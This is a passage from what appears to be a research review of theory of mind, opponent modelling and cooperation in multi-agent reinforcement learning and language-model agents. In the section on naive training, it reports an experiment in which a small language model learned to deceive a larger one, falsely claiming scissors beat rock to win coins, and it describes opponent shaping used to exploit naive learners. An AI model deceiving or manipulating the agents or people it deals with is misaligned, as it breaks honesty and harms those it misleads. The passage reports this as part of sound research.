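After training on ToM-Simple, the network that formed the opponent's beliefs also did well on ToM-Complex. It could apply what it had learned from ignorant opponents to mistaken ones when it was given correct information about what the opponent had seen. The network that had to work out when the opponent could see did much worse. After it was trained on any of the three simpler sets, the agent using it scored only 40–52% on ToM-Complex. These figures may overstate how well a typical network would do, because the researchers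 trained 20 networks for each setting and tested only the three that did best on validation trials.

This failure is strange because the module only has to detect whether a wall is in front of the opponent at each of five steps, a far simpler task than the subordinate's on the grid. On the grid, however, reward depended directly on what the dominant saw. In the modular agent, a mistake about the opponent's view matters only if it changes the opponent's belief, then its choice, and then the learner's best response. In the Informed set, it never does. A network that always answered "the opponent can see" would make no errors there, because those opponents do have true beliefs. ToM-Simple does penalise that answer, but evidently it still allowed rules that fail elsewhere.

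Networks for the learner's own perception transferred almost perfectly, even from Solo. Michelson and colleagues describe this as a basic asymmetry between learning about oneself and learning about others. This is partly because the learner's own perception matters in every trial, while the opponent's matters only in some. However, when a network formed the learner's own beliefs, accuracy on new trials was only 88%, although training had included the same patterns of swaps.

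### Using oneself as a model

A learner that is good at forming its own beliefs might reuse that ability to work out what others believe. According to simulation theory in psychology, people understand others this way, by imagining themselves in the other's position and running their own mental processes from there. The rival "theory theory" holds that children instead build and test a theory of how minds work, much as scientists do. There is suggestive evidence for simulation in scrub-jays, which hide food and move it if a competitor was watching. Jays that have stolen food themselves are more likely to move it, though simpler explanations can also account for this.

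A neural network can imitate simulation by sharing parameters, or using the same weights to process the learner's situation and the opponent's. Michelson and colleagues compared three arrangements. "Split" networks had separate weights for the learner and the opponent. "Shared" networks had one set of weights and learned from both sides. "Detached" networks also had one set, but learned it only from the learner's side and then applied it to the opponent.

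Sharing networks barely helped. Neither shared nor detached networks transferred better than split ones for the modules that perceived treats or formed beliefs. Shared networks were slightly better for the decision module and for all the modules together. No arrangement did consistently well on ToM-Complex.

The learner sees every event, so its own beliefs are always true and its experience never includes a blocked view, the case that matters most. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda (2025), in *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks*, tried to fill this gap by hiding random steps from the learner. They raised the chance of hiding each step from zero to a half during the first half of training. The agent processed five differently masked versions of each trial and merged the resulting beliefs. This improved the perception of treats in shared networks but did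 not consistently help other modules. They also describe letting the learner swap roles with the opponent, which would give it more natural experience of not knowing.

Even a perfect model of how an agent forms its own beliefs would not include when the other agent could see. Using oneself as a model of others has worked better for inferring goals. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent's policy takes a goal as an input. To infer another agent's goal, the learner searches for the goal that would make its own policy most likely to produce the actions it observed. In the games tested, agents that did this outperformed agents that treated the other player as part of the environment. They could draw on their own experience of pursuing such goals, whereas the learner in Standoff has no experience of being wrong.

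Representing beliefs can also help a model predict behaviour, though the gain may be small. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) compared models with and without a component for beliefs. The gap between them was largest after training on 15 maps, when the model with the component predicted another agent's target with 58.2% accuracy and the model without it reached 51.1%.

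### Agents tested on beliefs

Few studies, if any, directly test whether agents trained only by reward can recognise another agent's false belief. RL agents can easily hold false beliefs themselves. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), agents carried on as before when objects changed places outside their view, but the network that learned to predict their behaviour was a separate observer that did not act. The closest experiments with agents that do act test whether they can track beliefs in general.

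*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on a cooperative card game. In the version studied most, the players must group nine face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one and handles a hint card, which may be ambiguous or misleading. Players can see which cards their partner looks at, but not the colours. If a partner looks at two cards and puts one beside the other, the two cards are probably the same colour. Most of the reward comes from ending the game early with the cards grouped correctly, so players who can infer colours this way have a large advantage over those who check every card themselves.

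Agents could learn this game from reward, with some extra reward early in training for looking at new cards and placing correct hints, but they needed help with memory. When the environment kept showing each agent the colours it had already seen, two agents trained together with one of the methods ended the game early and won in 84% of games. Without that help, agents trained with the same method never did so, and a network with a stronger memory did so in only 1% of games. Five people without the help did so in 65% of their 25 games. Remembering what they had seen themselves was too hard for these agents, even without having to track what a partner had seen.

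Linear probes recovered card colours from the trained agents' memory more often than chance. This shows that the agents had information about the cards, some of it perhaps inferred from their partner's moves, but not that they represented what the partner believed. The game also has no controlled trials in which the partner is known to hold a false belief and the best move depends on that belief.

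In an earlier RL study, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) made beliefs an explicit input to the policy. According to Michelson and colleagues' summary, agents with estimates of others' beliefs performed better than agents without them, but much worse than agents that received the true beliefs.

Researchers have tested language-model agents more directly, but these agents' abilities don't come from reward alone. Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *ToM2Vec*, trained a model to predict its partner's reasoning in several games. During training, two copies of the model played together. The method compressed one copy's written reasoning into ten vectors, and the other copy learned to produce matching vectors from its own observations. This training also improved the model's performance on false-belief tests like the Sally-Anne test. The model learned from its partner's actual reasoning,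 and success at the games wasn't part of the training signal. That reasoning is far more informative about beliefs than a reward, and no human partner could supply it.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues reversed the usual test in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026). Language models had to produce a given belief in a character by moving objects and directing people between rooms, without telling the character anything. To make a character falsely believe that an object is in the kitchen, for example, an agent could let them see it there, send them away and then move it. Across 600 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, although its performance varied more with the context. Both the models and the people found false beliefs harder to produce than true ones. This fits the extra step in the formula,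 since the agent has to control both where the object goes and which of its moves the character sees.

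## Giving the learner an explicit model of other agents

The agents that learned the food game and Yōkai from reward had general-purpose networks, in which any information about other players had to form as a by-product of earning reward. A designer can instead add a component that predicts what co-players know or will do, and feed its output to the policy. Write an ordinary policy as π(a | h), where *a* is the action and *h* the history of observations. With the extra component, it becomes

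π(a | h, m), where m = f(h)

and *m* is an estimate of the co-players' goals, beliefs or next actions.

A component that models the co-player usually provides a better training signal than reward alone. It can learn from what the co-player actually did or believed, if the designer records this during training, whereas the reward depends on much besides whether the agent judged its co-player correctly. The component's estimate adds no information, because the component computes it from a history that the policy already had.

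### A separate observer

ToMnet, the network in *Machine Theory of Mind*, is an early design from 2018 that observes other agents but does not act itself. A "character net" turns a record of an agent's past episodes into a vector that summarises its lasting traits, such as which object it prefers. A "mental state net" turns the current episode so far into a second vector. A "prediction net" combines both vectors with the current scene and outputs probabilities for the agent's next action, the object it will take and the squares it will visit. Training adjusts all three nets to match what the agent did, and involves no reward for ToMnet.

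The researchers tested ToMnet on a grid version of the Sally-Anne test. An agent saw its preferred object, walked away to reach a first goal, and then had to return. In some trials, the objects swapped places when the agent reached that goal. If the agent couldn't see the swap, it headed back to the old location. ToMnet, which could see the swap, predicted this. It made much the same predictions when trained without any swaps. It may have learned that an agent's beliefs persist until the agent sees something new, or only that nearby squares affect an agent's next step more than distant ones.

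ToMnet saw the whole grid, and its designers left it to future work to put such a network inside an agent that acts.

### A policy that receives estimated beliefs

In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) built a model of other agents into the learner. In their environment, SymmToM, three or four agents move around a grid and collect pieces of information. Each agent starts with some of the pieces, and all of them know who started with what. On each turn, an agent can move one square and say one piece it knows. It sees the whole grid but hears only agents on neighbouring squares. It earns reward by hearing pieces that are new to it and by telling others pieces that are new to them. Once it has every piece, it can collect a large reward at its recharge base, where it forgets what it learned from others. Knowing what the others know helps an agent choose what to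 say and whom to approach, but it can't hear most of their conversations.

The added component takes the agents' positions and the words the agent heard, and keeps a table of beliefs, *K*. The entry Kᵢⱼ is 1 if the agent believes that agent *j* knows piece *i*, and 0 otherwise:

Kᵢⱼ = 1 if *j* started with piece *i*, has just heard it, or already knew it, unless *j* has just used its recharge base

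When the agent speaks or hears another agent speak, it assumes that everyone in the speaker's range heard. For conversations out of earshot, Sclar and colleagues tried three kinds of guess. In the conservative version, the agent assumes that nobody said anything. In the greedy version, it assumes that each agent said the piece of information that the fewest listeners knew. The third version uses a small neural network to estimate the probability of each piece. The policy network then receives *K* along with the usual observations, and outputs a move and a piece to say.

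The experiments covered 12 combinations of grid size, number of agents and number of pieces. Averaged over all 12, the rewards per agent were:

| Learner | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No memory | 22.6 |
| General-purpose recurrent memory | 24.4 |
| Belief table, learned guesses | 23.2 |
| Belief table, conservative guesses | 31.7 |
| Belief table, greedy guesses | 32.7 |
| True knowledge of every agent supplied | 44.8 |
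| Hand-written strategy | 64.0 |

Sclar and colleagues report an average gain of 42% over the learner with general-purpose memory, using the best belief table for each combination. But this gain depended on hand-written rules. When the agent had to learn how to fill in the missing conversations, it did slightly worse than the learner with general-purpose memory. The experiment is good evidence that a policy benefits from receiving well-made beliefs, but not that agents can easily learn to form them.

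Agents given everyone's true knowledge earned 37% more than those using greedy guesses, so better estimates would be valuable. But even the agents with true knowledge did much worse than the hand-written strategy, in which agents meet in the middle, take turns saying everything they know and then go to their bases. In the largest setting, the greedy version earned 16, the agents with true knowledge 33 and the hand-written strategy 99. Most of the greedy version's shortfall in that setting came from agents failing to learn what to do, even with correct beliefs.

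The researchers also put the trained agents in staged situations that called for theory of mind. The agents mostly failed when they had to remember what they had heard or infer a conversation out of earshot. About three quarters of the time, they passed a test of second-order theory of mind, which concerns what one agent thinks another is thinking. But the agent without memory passed it 74% of the time, so success probably didn't require any record of what others knew.

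### Rewarding accurate predictions of beliefs

A designer can also make prediction part of the reward, as Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) did in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. From an agent's observations, one part of its network outputs the agent's own beliefs about the world, which it learns from the correct answers. Another part predicts the beliefs of every other agent. The policy chooses an action using the agent's own beliefs and other features of what it observes, and the agent receives

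r = r_task − λ × (average error in predicting the other agents' beliefs)

where λ sets how much prediction matters. The agent can raise this reward by predicting better, but also by acting differently, for example by moving to where it can watch the others. Training requires access to the other agents' beliefs, which their own networks output. After training, the agent no longer needs this access, so it could in principle play with people.

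Oguntola and colleagues tested the method in a game of deception with two "good" agents, one adversary and two landmarks, one of which is the target. The good agents receive information about their distance from the target, while the adversary has to guess which landmark it is from their movements. The good agents score well if one of them is near the target and the adversary is far from it. Their average score was 1.889 with no belief outputs, 2.209 with beliefs about the world only, and 2.760 when they were also rewarded for predicting others' beliefs. When the adversary received the extra reward instead, its score rose from −15.17 to −14.01 and the good agents' score fell to 1.636.

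These results are preliminary, as Oguntola and colleagues say, since they come from five training runs in one simple game. The game also makes it hard to tell why the extra reward helped. An adversary that never learns which landmark is the target has beliefs that are easy to predict, so the good agents may have earned the extra reward just by keeping it ignorant, which the game already rewarded. The good agents' beliefs about the target are usually right, so an adversary that predicts them has also found the target. In both cases, the extra reward favoured winning play whether or not the agent reasoned about beliefs.

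### Learning from a partner's reasoning

ToM2Vec, in which Sivakumaran and colleagues trained a model to predict its partner's reasoning as ten vectors, takes those vectors from the partner's hidden states. A hidden state is the long vector that a language model produces for each token (a word or part of one) as it writes. The training procedure takes the hidden states at the beginning and end of the partner's written reasoning, divides the sentences into eight chunks, and takes one more from the middle of each. The learner generates its own ten vectors, or "latent tokens", and the training loss is

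1 − (average cosine similarity between matching vectors)

which is 0 if each pair points in the same direction. During play, the learner first generates its ten tokens, then reasons and acts with them as part of its context. The researchers chose vectors over words because a sentence tends to commit the model to one guess about its partner, whereas a vector can combine several.

One study trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and compared it with several alternatives on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked and on a test in the style of Sally-Anne. In this test, the model watches one player put three ingredients in closed cupboards and leave. A second player then moves the ingredients, and the model has to say where the first player will look for them.

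| Method | Cooking score | Accuracy on false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 94.7 | 0.74 |
| Prompt to think about the partner | 96.4 | 0.82 |
| Training to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 | 0.86 |
| Majority vote over three attempts | 98.7 | 0.88 |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 | 0.88 |
| Partner's actual plan supplied | 117.7 | Not tested |

In the cooking game, ToM2Vec produced about half the improvement that came from giving the model its partner's actual plan. The training did not reward cooking, so this gain came from learning to predict the partner. With GPT-5.4, a much stronger partner from another developer, ToM2Vec still scored 17.3 points more than the untrained model.

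The false-belief result is weaker. It rests on 50 runs, and a majority vote did as well without any training or added model of the other player, so more consistent reasoning could explain the gain. Direct questions during the cooking game provide better evidence. When asked what its partner believed it was trying to do, ToM2Vec chose correctly from six options 52.3% of the time, against 41.7% for the untrained model. In a negotiation game, the share of successful deals rose from 62% to 71%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

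### When a model of others earns more

An agent gains little from even a perfect model of other agents if it can learn the right response by trial and error. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, tested this with hand-built agents in Colored Trails. In this game, players move towards their goals across a board of coloured tiles and give up a chip of the matching colour for each tile they enter. Two bidders each offer the same responder a trade of chips, and the responder accepts whichever offer helps it more, or neither.

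A bidder without theory of mind keeps a tally of which offers she has accepted in the past. A bidder with first-order theory of mind also imagines itself in the other players' positions and works out what they would do given their goals and chips. After 1,000 practice games, the researchers measured how many points a bidder gained by negotiating against a rival without theory of mind:

| Environment | Without theory of mind | With first-order theory of mind |
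|---|---|---|
| Same board, chips and goals every game | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| New board, chips and goals every game | 0 | 22.0 |

On a fixed board, the tally contains nearly everything the bidder needs. If the board changes each time, the bidder will almost never see the same one twice, because five colours and 25 tiles allow 5²⁵ possible boards, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. A bidder that relies on the tally starts out assuming that the responder will accept anything, so it keeps asking for all her chips. A bidder with theory of mind can still work out what the responder needs on a board it has never seen.

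The 22-point gain probably overstates the benefit for a deep RL agent. The tally treats each board separately, whereas a neural network could learn from other boards that responders refuse to give up everything for nothing. De Weerd and colleagues also gave the bidder with theory of mind the game's rules and the players' goals, which a learner would have to discover.

Theory of mind can also benefit an individual agent without benefiting the competing agents as a group. On the fixed board, when both bidders used second-order theory of mind, each gained 14.4 points, slightly less than when neither used any. They had to make better offers to compete with each other, which raised the responder's gain from 21.4 to 28.1 points.

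In the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues), Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues asked when such reasoning spreads through a population. Their agents play the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or postpone. Each postponement doubles a shared resource, and whoever ends the game gets the larger part. Both players gain if they wait, but each wants to end the game just before the other does.

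An agent's strategy consists of the step *t* at which it would stop without reasoning and the number *k* of reasoning steps it takes. An agent with t = 6 and k = 0 stops at step 6. With k = 1, it expects its opponent to stop at step 6, so it stops at step 5. With k = 2, it expects its opponent to stop at step 5, so it stops at step 4. Agents sometimes make mistakes in this reasoning. Successful strategies spread because other agents copy them, though imperfectly.

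*Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports that strategies with theory of mind came to dominate under a wide range of conditions, provided that reasoning was imperfect and higher future gains were possible but uncertain. In the version of the model that best fitted data from human players, two steps of reasoning were most common and more than three were rare, even though the model had no penalty for reasoning. The paper describes the expectation of higher future rewards as essential for theory of mind to appear. Without that expectation, an agent would do best to stop at once whatever its opponent intended, so predicting the opponent would have no value.

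Deep RL experiments also suggest that the benefit depends on how much there is to learn about co-players. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) compared a standard RL agent, which had no opponent model, with agents that modelled opponents in several ways. The differences between methods generally grew as the opponents became more varied. The best thing to predict also depended on the game. Predicting the opponent's next action and current observation helped in a simple form of poker, where a hand lasts two or three steps. Predicting future states of the game worked well in a food-gathering game where agents could see everything, but did worse than having no model in a chase game with a restricted view and similar opponents.

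### Whether an explicit model is necessary

The main argument against these components follows from the formula at the start. Since *m* is computed from *h*, the policy π(a | h, f(h)) depends only on *h*. So for any agent with an explicit model, there is a policy without one that acts identically and earns the same reward. As Lenaerts and colleagues summarise it, an evolutionary model led the economist Dale Stahl to a related conclusion in 1993, that taking the right action is as good as being smart.

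Agents without an explicit model can also learn something about others' intentions. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks, with rewards for covering all of them and penalties for collisions. The agents had no memory and no component for predicting each other. A linear probe on one agent's network still predicted which landmark another agent would end up covering with 50–70% accuracy, against 33% by chance. The probe was less accurate on the raw observations, so the network had made this information easier to extract.

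The argument is correct about which policies can exist, but it doesn't show which ones training will find. A recurrent network could in principle compute the belief table in SymmToM, but the recurrent agents earned much less reward than those that received the table. The tallying bidder in Colored Trails could eventually learn every board, but only after more games than anyone could run. In both cases, the explicit model gave the learner knowledge that it would otherwise have needed far more experience to acquire.

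However, some comparisons may overstate how much an explicit model helps. In Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues' experiments, the agent without an opponent model also had no memory, while their method used recurrent networks, so some of its advantage may have come from remembering earlier events. SymmToM's result is more convincing because it included a learner with memory but no belief table.

An agent that misjudges others does not always need an explicit model of them. With standard training, Matiisen and colleagues' agents each settled on favourite landmarks. In one run, an agent took the third landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three. The researchers then paired it with two scripted agents that always went to fixed landmarks. The team succeeded in 78% of episodes when the scripted agents left the third landmark free, but in only 5% when they left the first free.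 Randomly changing the agents' order in each training episode greatly reduced this problem without adding a model of the other agents. An agent could no longer rely on a particular partner going to the same place, so it had to respond to where the others were heading.

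## Why separately rewarded agents stop cooperating, and which changes to training prevent it

An agent that predicts its co-player well can use those predictions to cooperate with it or to exploit it. In a social dilemma, the agent's own reward favours exploitation, so better predictions alone do not make agents cooperate. The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

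### The pull towards defection

With the usual payoffs, the learner's rewards are:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 5 | 1 |

The learner earns more by defecting whatever the co-player does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the co-player defects. The same is true for the co-player. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

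Suppose the learner cooperates with probability *p* and the co-player with probability *q*. Weighting the four rewards by their probabilities gives the learner's expected reward:

V = 3pq + 0 × p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1 × (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

Many RL methods adjust a policy along the gradient of its expected reward, which is the rate at which the reward changes as the policy changes. Here the gradient in *p* is

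∂V/∂p = −1 − q = −(1 + q)

Since *q* lies between 0 and 1, this is always negative. The learner moves towards defection whatever the co-player does, and moves fastest when the co-player always cooperates. The same is true of the co-player, so both end up defecting and earning 1 each. They are using naive multi-agent RL, in which each agent maximises its own reward and ignores that its co-players are learning too.

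The gradient of the learner's expected reward in *q* is 4 − *p*, so the co-player's cooperation raises the learner's reward by at least 3 points, while it lowers the co-player's own by at most 2. But the co-player's reward does not include the learner's gain, so that gain has no effect on the co-player's training.

### Why repetition is not enough

If the same players meet again and remember the last round, the co-player can respond to what the learner did. Suppose that cooperating now raises the probability that the co-player cooperates in the next round by *d*, and that a reward one round later counts γ times as much. The effect of cooperating now becomes

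−(1 + q) + γd(4 − p)

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so *d* is 1. If γ is 0.9 and both players otherwise cooperate, the effect is −2 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.7. A learner that defects once gains 2 points immediately but loses 3 in the next round, which discounting reduces to 2.7, so it does better to keep cooperating. Always defecting is also stable, because *d* is 0 against a co-player that always defects, and the learner can only lose by cooperating.

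Naive learners usually end up in the second situation because an untrained co-player's choices hardly depend on what the learner did. This means *d* is close to 0 and the gradient is almost the same as in a single round, so the learner becomes less cooperative after every kind of round, including those in which the co-player cooperated. Both players stop cooperating before either has learned to reward the other for it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used a version of the game in which mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection −2. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs.

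Naive learning does not always lead to defection. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that agents can learn to cooperate if they estimate the value of each action and start with estimates that are too high. These agents can move from always defecting to a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. The result does not cover the payoffs above, because Pavlov punishes a defection for only one round. The defector loses 2γ, which is always less than the 2 points it gained. But the proof shows that the outcome depends on the starting point as well as the rewards. Against a co-player that chooses at random, as an untrained one might, always defecting is the only stable policy.

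### Changing the reward

Most social dilemmas outside game theory involve long sequences of actions. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore defined a sequential social dilemma, in which cooperating and defecting are whole policies. The average returns from pairing these policies create the same conflict as the payoffs in a one-shot dilemma. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid and can fire a beam that, after two hits, removes the other agent for a while. Firing earns no reward directly. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often if apples were scarce or if a hit agent stayed away for longer. When apples were plentiful, they fired less because they had less to gain from it, not because they had learned to reward each other's restraint.

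Researchers then tried adding social preferences to the reward. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) borrowed a model of fairness from behavioural economics:

adjusted reward = own reward − v × (average amount by which others are ahead) − g × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

The weights *v* and *g* roughly represent envy and guilt, and the comparisons use each agent's recent rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator is 5 points ahead, so it receives 5 − 5*g*. If *g* is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 points it would get for cooperating. Guilt can therefore keep two cooperators cooperating, but an agent that expects the other to defect still does better by defecting.

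Hughes and colleagues tested the two terms in five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clear waste. When all five agents had the guilt term, two of them cleaned consistently and the group earned much more than standard agents did. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. A single envious agent could be enough to protect the apples in this game, because it learned to fine agents that took too many.

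The guilt term made agents easy to exploit, so it worked only if nearly all of them had it. The envy term did not help in Cleanup, because fining an agent does not directly teach it to clean. In Harvest, the fines also wiped out a large part of the group's gains, because each fine took 1 point from the agent that imposed it and 50 from the agent that received it.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave agents a bonus for affecting what others do:

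bonus = Σⱼ KL( P(aⱼ | a, s) ‖ P(aⱼ | s) )

The first distribution gives the probabilities of co-player *j*'s next actions after the agent's actual action *a* in situation *s*. The second averages over the other actions the agent could have taken. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two differ, and is zero if the agent's action made no difference. Groups with this bonus earned more reward in both Cleanup and Harvest. In one Cleanup run, the agent with the bonus moved only when it was going to collect an apple, so its movement signalled to another agent that there was an apple outside that agent's view.

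The bonus rewards harmful influence as well as helpful influence, so an agent would also earn it by frightening others away from the apples. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be uncooperative. They argue that this problem disappears if agents influence each other only through messages, because a listener trained on its own reward will learn to ignore messages that don't help it, but this protection depends on the listener continuing to learn.

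### Naive training of language models

Language models already have knowledge of human norms when they start these games, so naive training might affect them differently. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using three games of ten rounds each.

The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The prompt left the game unnamed and called the actions A and B, to make it harder for a model to rely on what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma.

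In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to each player, and both can see all the values. The players simultaneously state how many of each item they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive shares in proportion to their requests:

items received = 10 × own request / (sum of both requests)

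For example, suppose two players divide ten hats and ten books. Each hat is worth 10 points to the first player and 1 to the second, and each book is worth 1 to the first and 10 to the second. If each player asks only for the items it values more, both earn 100 points. If both ask for everything, each gets five hats and five books and earns 55. If only one asks for everything, it gets all of the items it values more and half of the others, which earns it 105, while the other player earns 50.

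The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each holds a hidden rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message and then makes a request, and the game reveals the hands and requests before the next round. The best joint strategy is to be honest and give all the coins to the player with the winning hand, which earns each player an average of 50 points per round. If both always ask for everything, they average 27.5.

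Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families through self-play, using GRPO with each player's own score as its reward. To adapt GRPO to games with several rounds, they grouped complete games that started from the same random seed. A player's advantage in a round was its return from that round onwards, minus the average return in the other games of the group.

Naive training led to greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's average reward began above the 1 point that mutual defection earns, then drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, agents told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi also found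 greedy play in the prisoner's dilemma, using Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and a different RL method (*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, 2025).

These results show that naive training removes cooperative habits, but the starting scores are weak evidence of how cooperative the models were before training. Two players choosing at random in the prisoner's dilemma would average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points, which is also well above the 1 point each gets when both defect.

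A second experiment gives better evidence that existing models can be too trusting. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that did not learn during the experiment. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. In some games it held scissors against rock, falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, and told the larger model to ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in one published example its reasoning dealt with the arithmetic and did not question the claim. A single run against GPT-5 nano had the same result. Both opponents were set to low reasoning effort and might have caught the lie at a higher setting.

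### Rewarding the group's total

The obvious remedy is to give every player the sum of all the rewards. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the two players' expected rewards add up to 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq, and the gradient in *p* becomes

3 − 2q

This is always positive, so the learner moves towards cooperation whatever the co-player does. It is largest when *q* is 0, so the push towards cooperation is strongest when the co-player always defects, because the learner then gives up 1 point by cooperating and the co-player gains 4.

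In Piche and colleagues' experiments with the game Trust-and-Split, agents trained on summed rewards averaged 49.9 points with each other, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents from naive training, they averaged 17.5 points while their opponents averaged 50.6, and they would have earned more by being greedy themselves. Summed rewards therefore suit a group whose members are all trained this way, but leave an agent open to exploitation by greedy outsiders.

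### Shaping what a co-player learns

In opponent shaping, each agent keeps its own reward but learns from it differently, taking into account how its behaviour affects what its co-player will learn. The first such method for deep RL was Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), from Foerster and colleagues.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, such as their network weights, and let V₁ and V₂ be the players' expected returns. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner instead tries to raise

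V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Δθ₂ is the step that a naive co-player would take next, and η is its learning rate. This step depends on θ₁, since what the co-player gains from each action depends on how the learner behaves. Expanding the expression for a small step adds a second term to the learner's gradient:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The new term multiplies how much the learner benefits from a change in the co-player's policy by how much the learner can affect that change.

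In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the extra term pushes the learner further towards defection. The learner gains 4 − p from the co-player's cooperation, but cooperating more strengthens the co-player's incentive to defect, so the second factor is −1 and the extra term is −η(4 − p). In the repeated game, the learner can also change how it responds to the co-player's last move. If it becomes more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, the co-player's *d* rises and the co-player learns to cooperate. A naive learner's update leaves out this benefit because it comes only after the co-player has learned.

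Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round in the repeated game, close to the −1 for full cooperation, and most learned something like tit-for-tat. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than naive learners do against each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

Shaping can therefore be a form of exploitation, as Garcia Segura and colleagues showed with language models. Their "shaper" updated its weights only after its co-player had updated several times, so its reward included the effects of the co-player's learning. It steered naive learners into outcomes that favoured the shaper in the prisoner's dilemma and two other competitive games. The same method improved coordination in games where the players' interests were closer.

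LOLA also has practical problems. It needs the co-player's parameters, or an estimate of them. In a grid game where players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they knew each other's parameters, but only about 60% were when they had to estimate them. LOLA also assumes that the co-player is naive, which is false if the co-player uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. According to Piche and colleagues, the computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules LOLA out for language models.

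### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) removed the simulated learning step. It built on *LOQA* (2024), which influences the value a co-player expects from each of its actions. The method assumes that the co-player tries to maximise its own return and chooses actions with higher expected returns more often. An action's value to the co-player depends partly on what the learner does afterwards, so the learner can encourage an action by following it with something that benefits the co-player, or discourage it by following it with something that harms the co-player.

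Let A₁(t) and A₂(t) be the advantages of the learner and the co-player in round *t*. Ordinary training makes the learner's action in round *t* more likely if A₁(t) is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) with

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ × S(t) × A₂(t)

S(t) = Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds *k* < *t*

S(t) measures how well the learner has done so far, with recent rounds counting for more. β sets the weight of the new term, whose effect depends on two signs:

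| Learner's past advantages, S(t) | Co-player's current advantage, A₂(t) | Effect on the learner's current action | Researchers' name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More likely | Cooperative |
| Positive | Negative | Less likely | Empathetic |
| Negative | Positive | Less likely | Vengeful |
| Negative | Negative | More likely | Spiteful |

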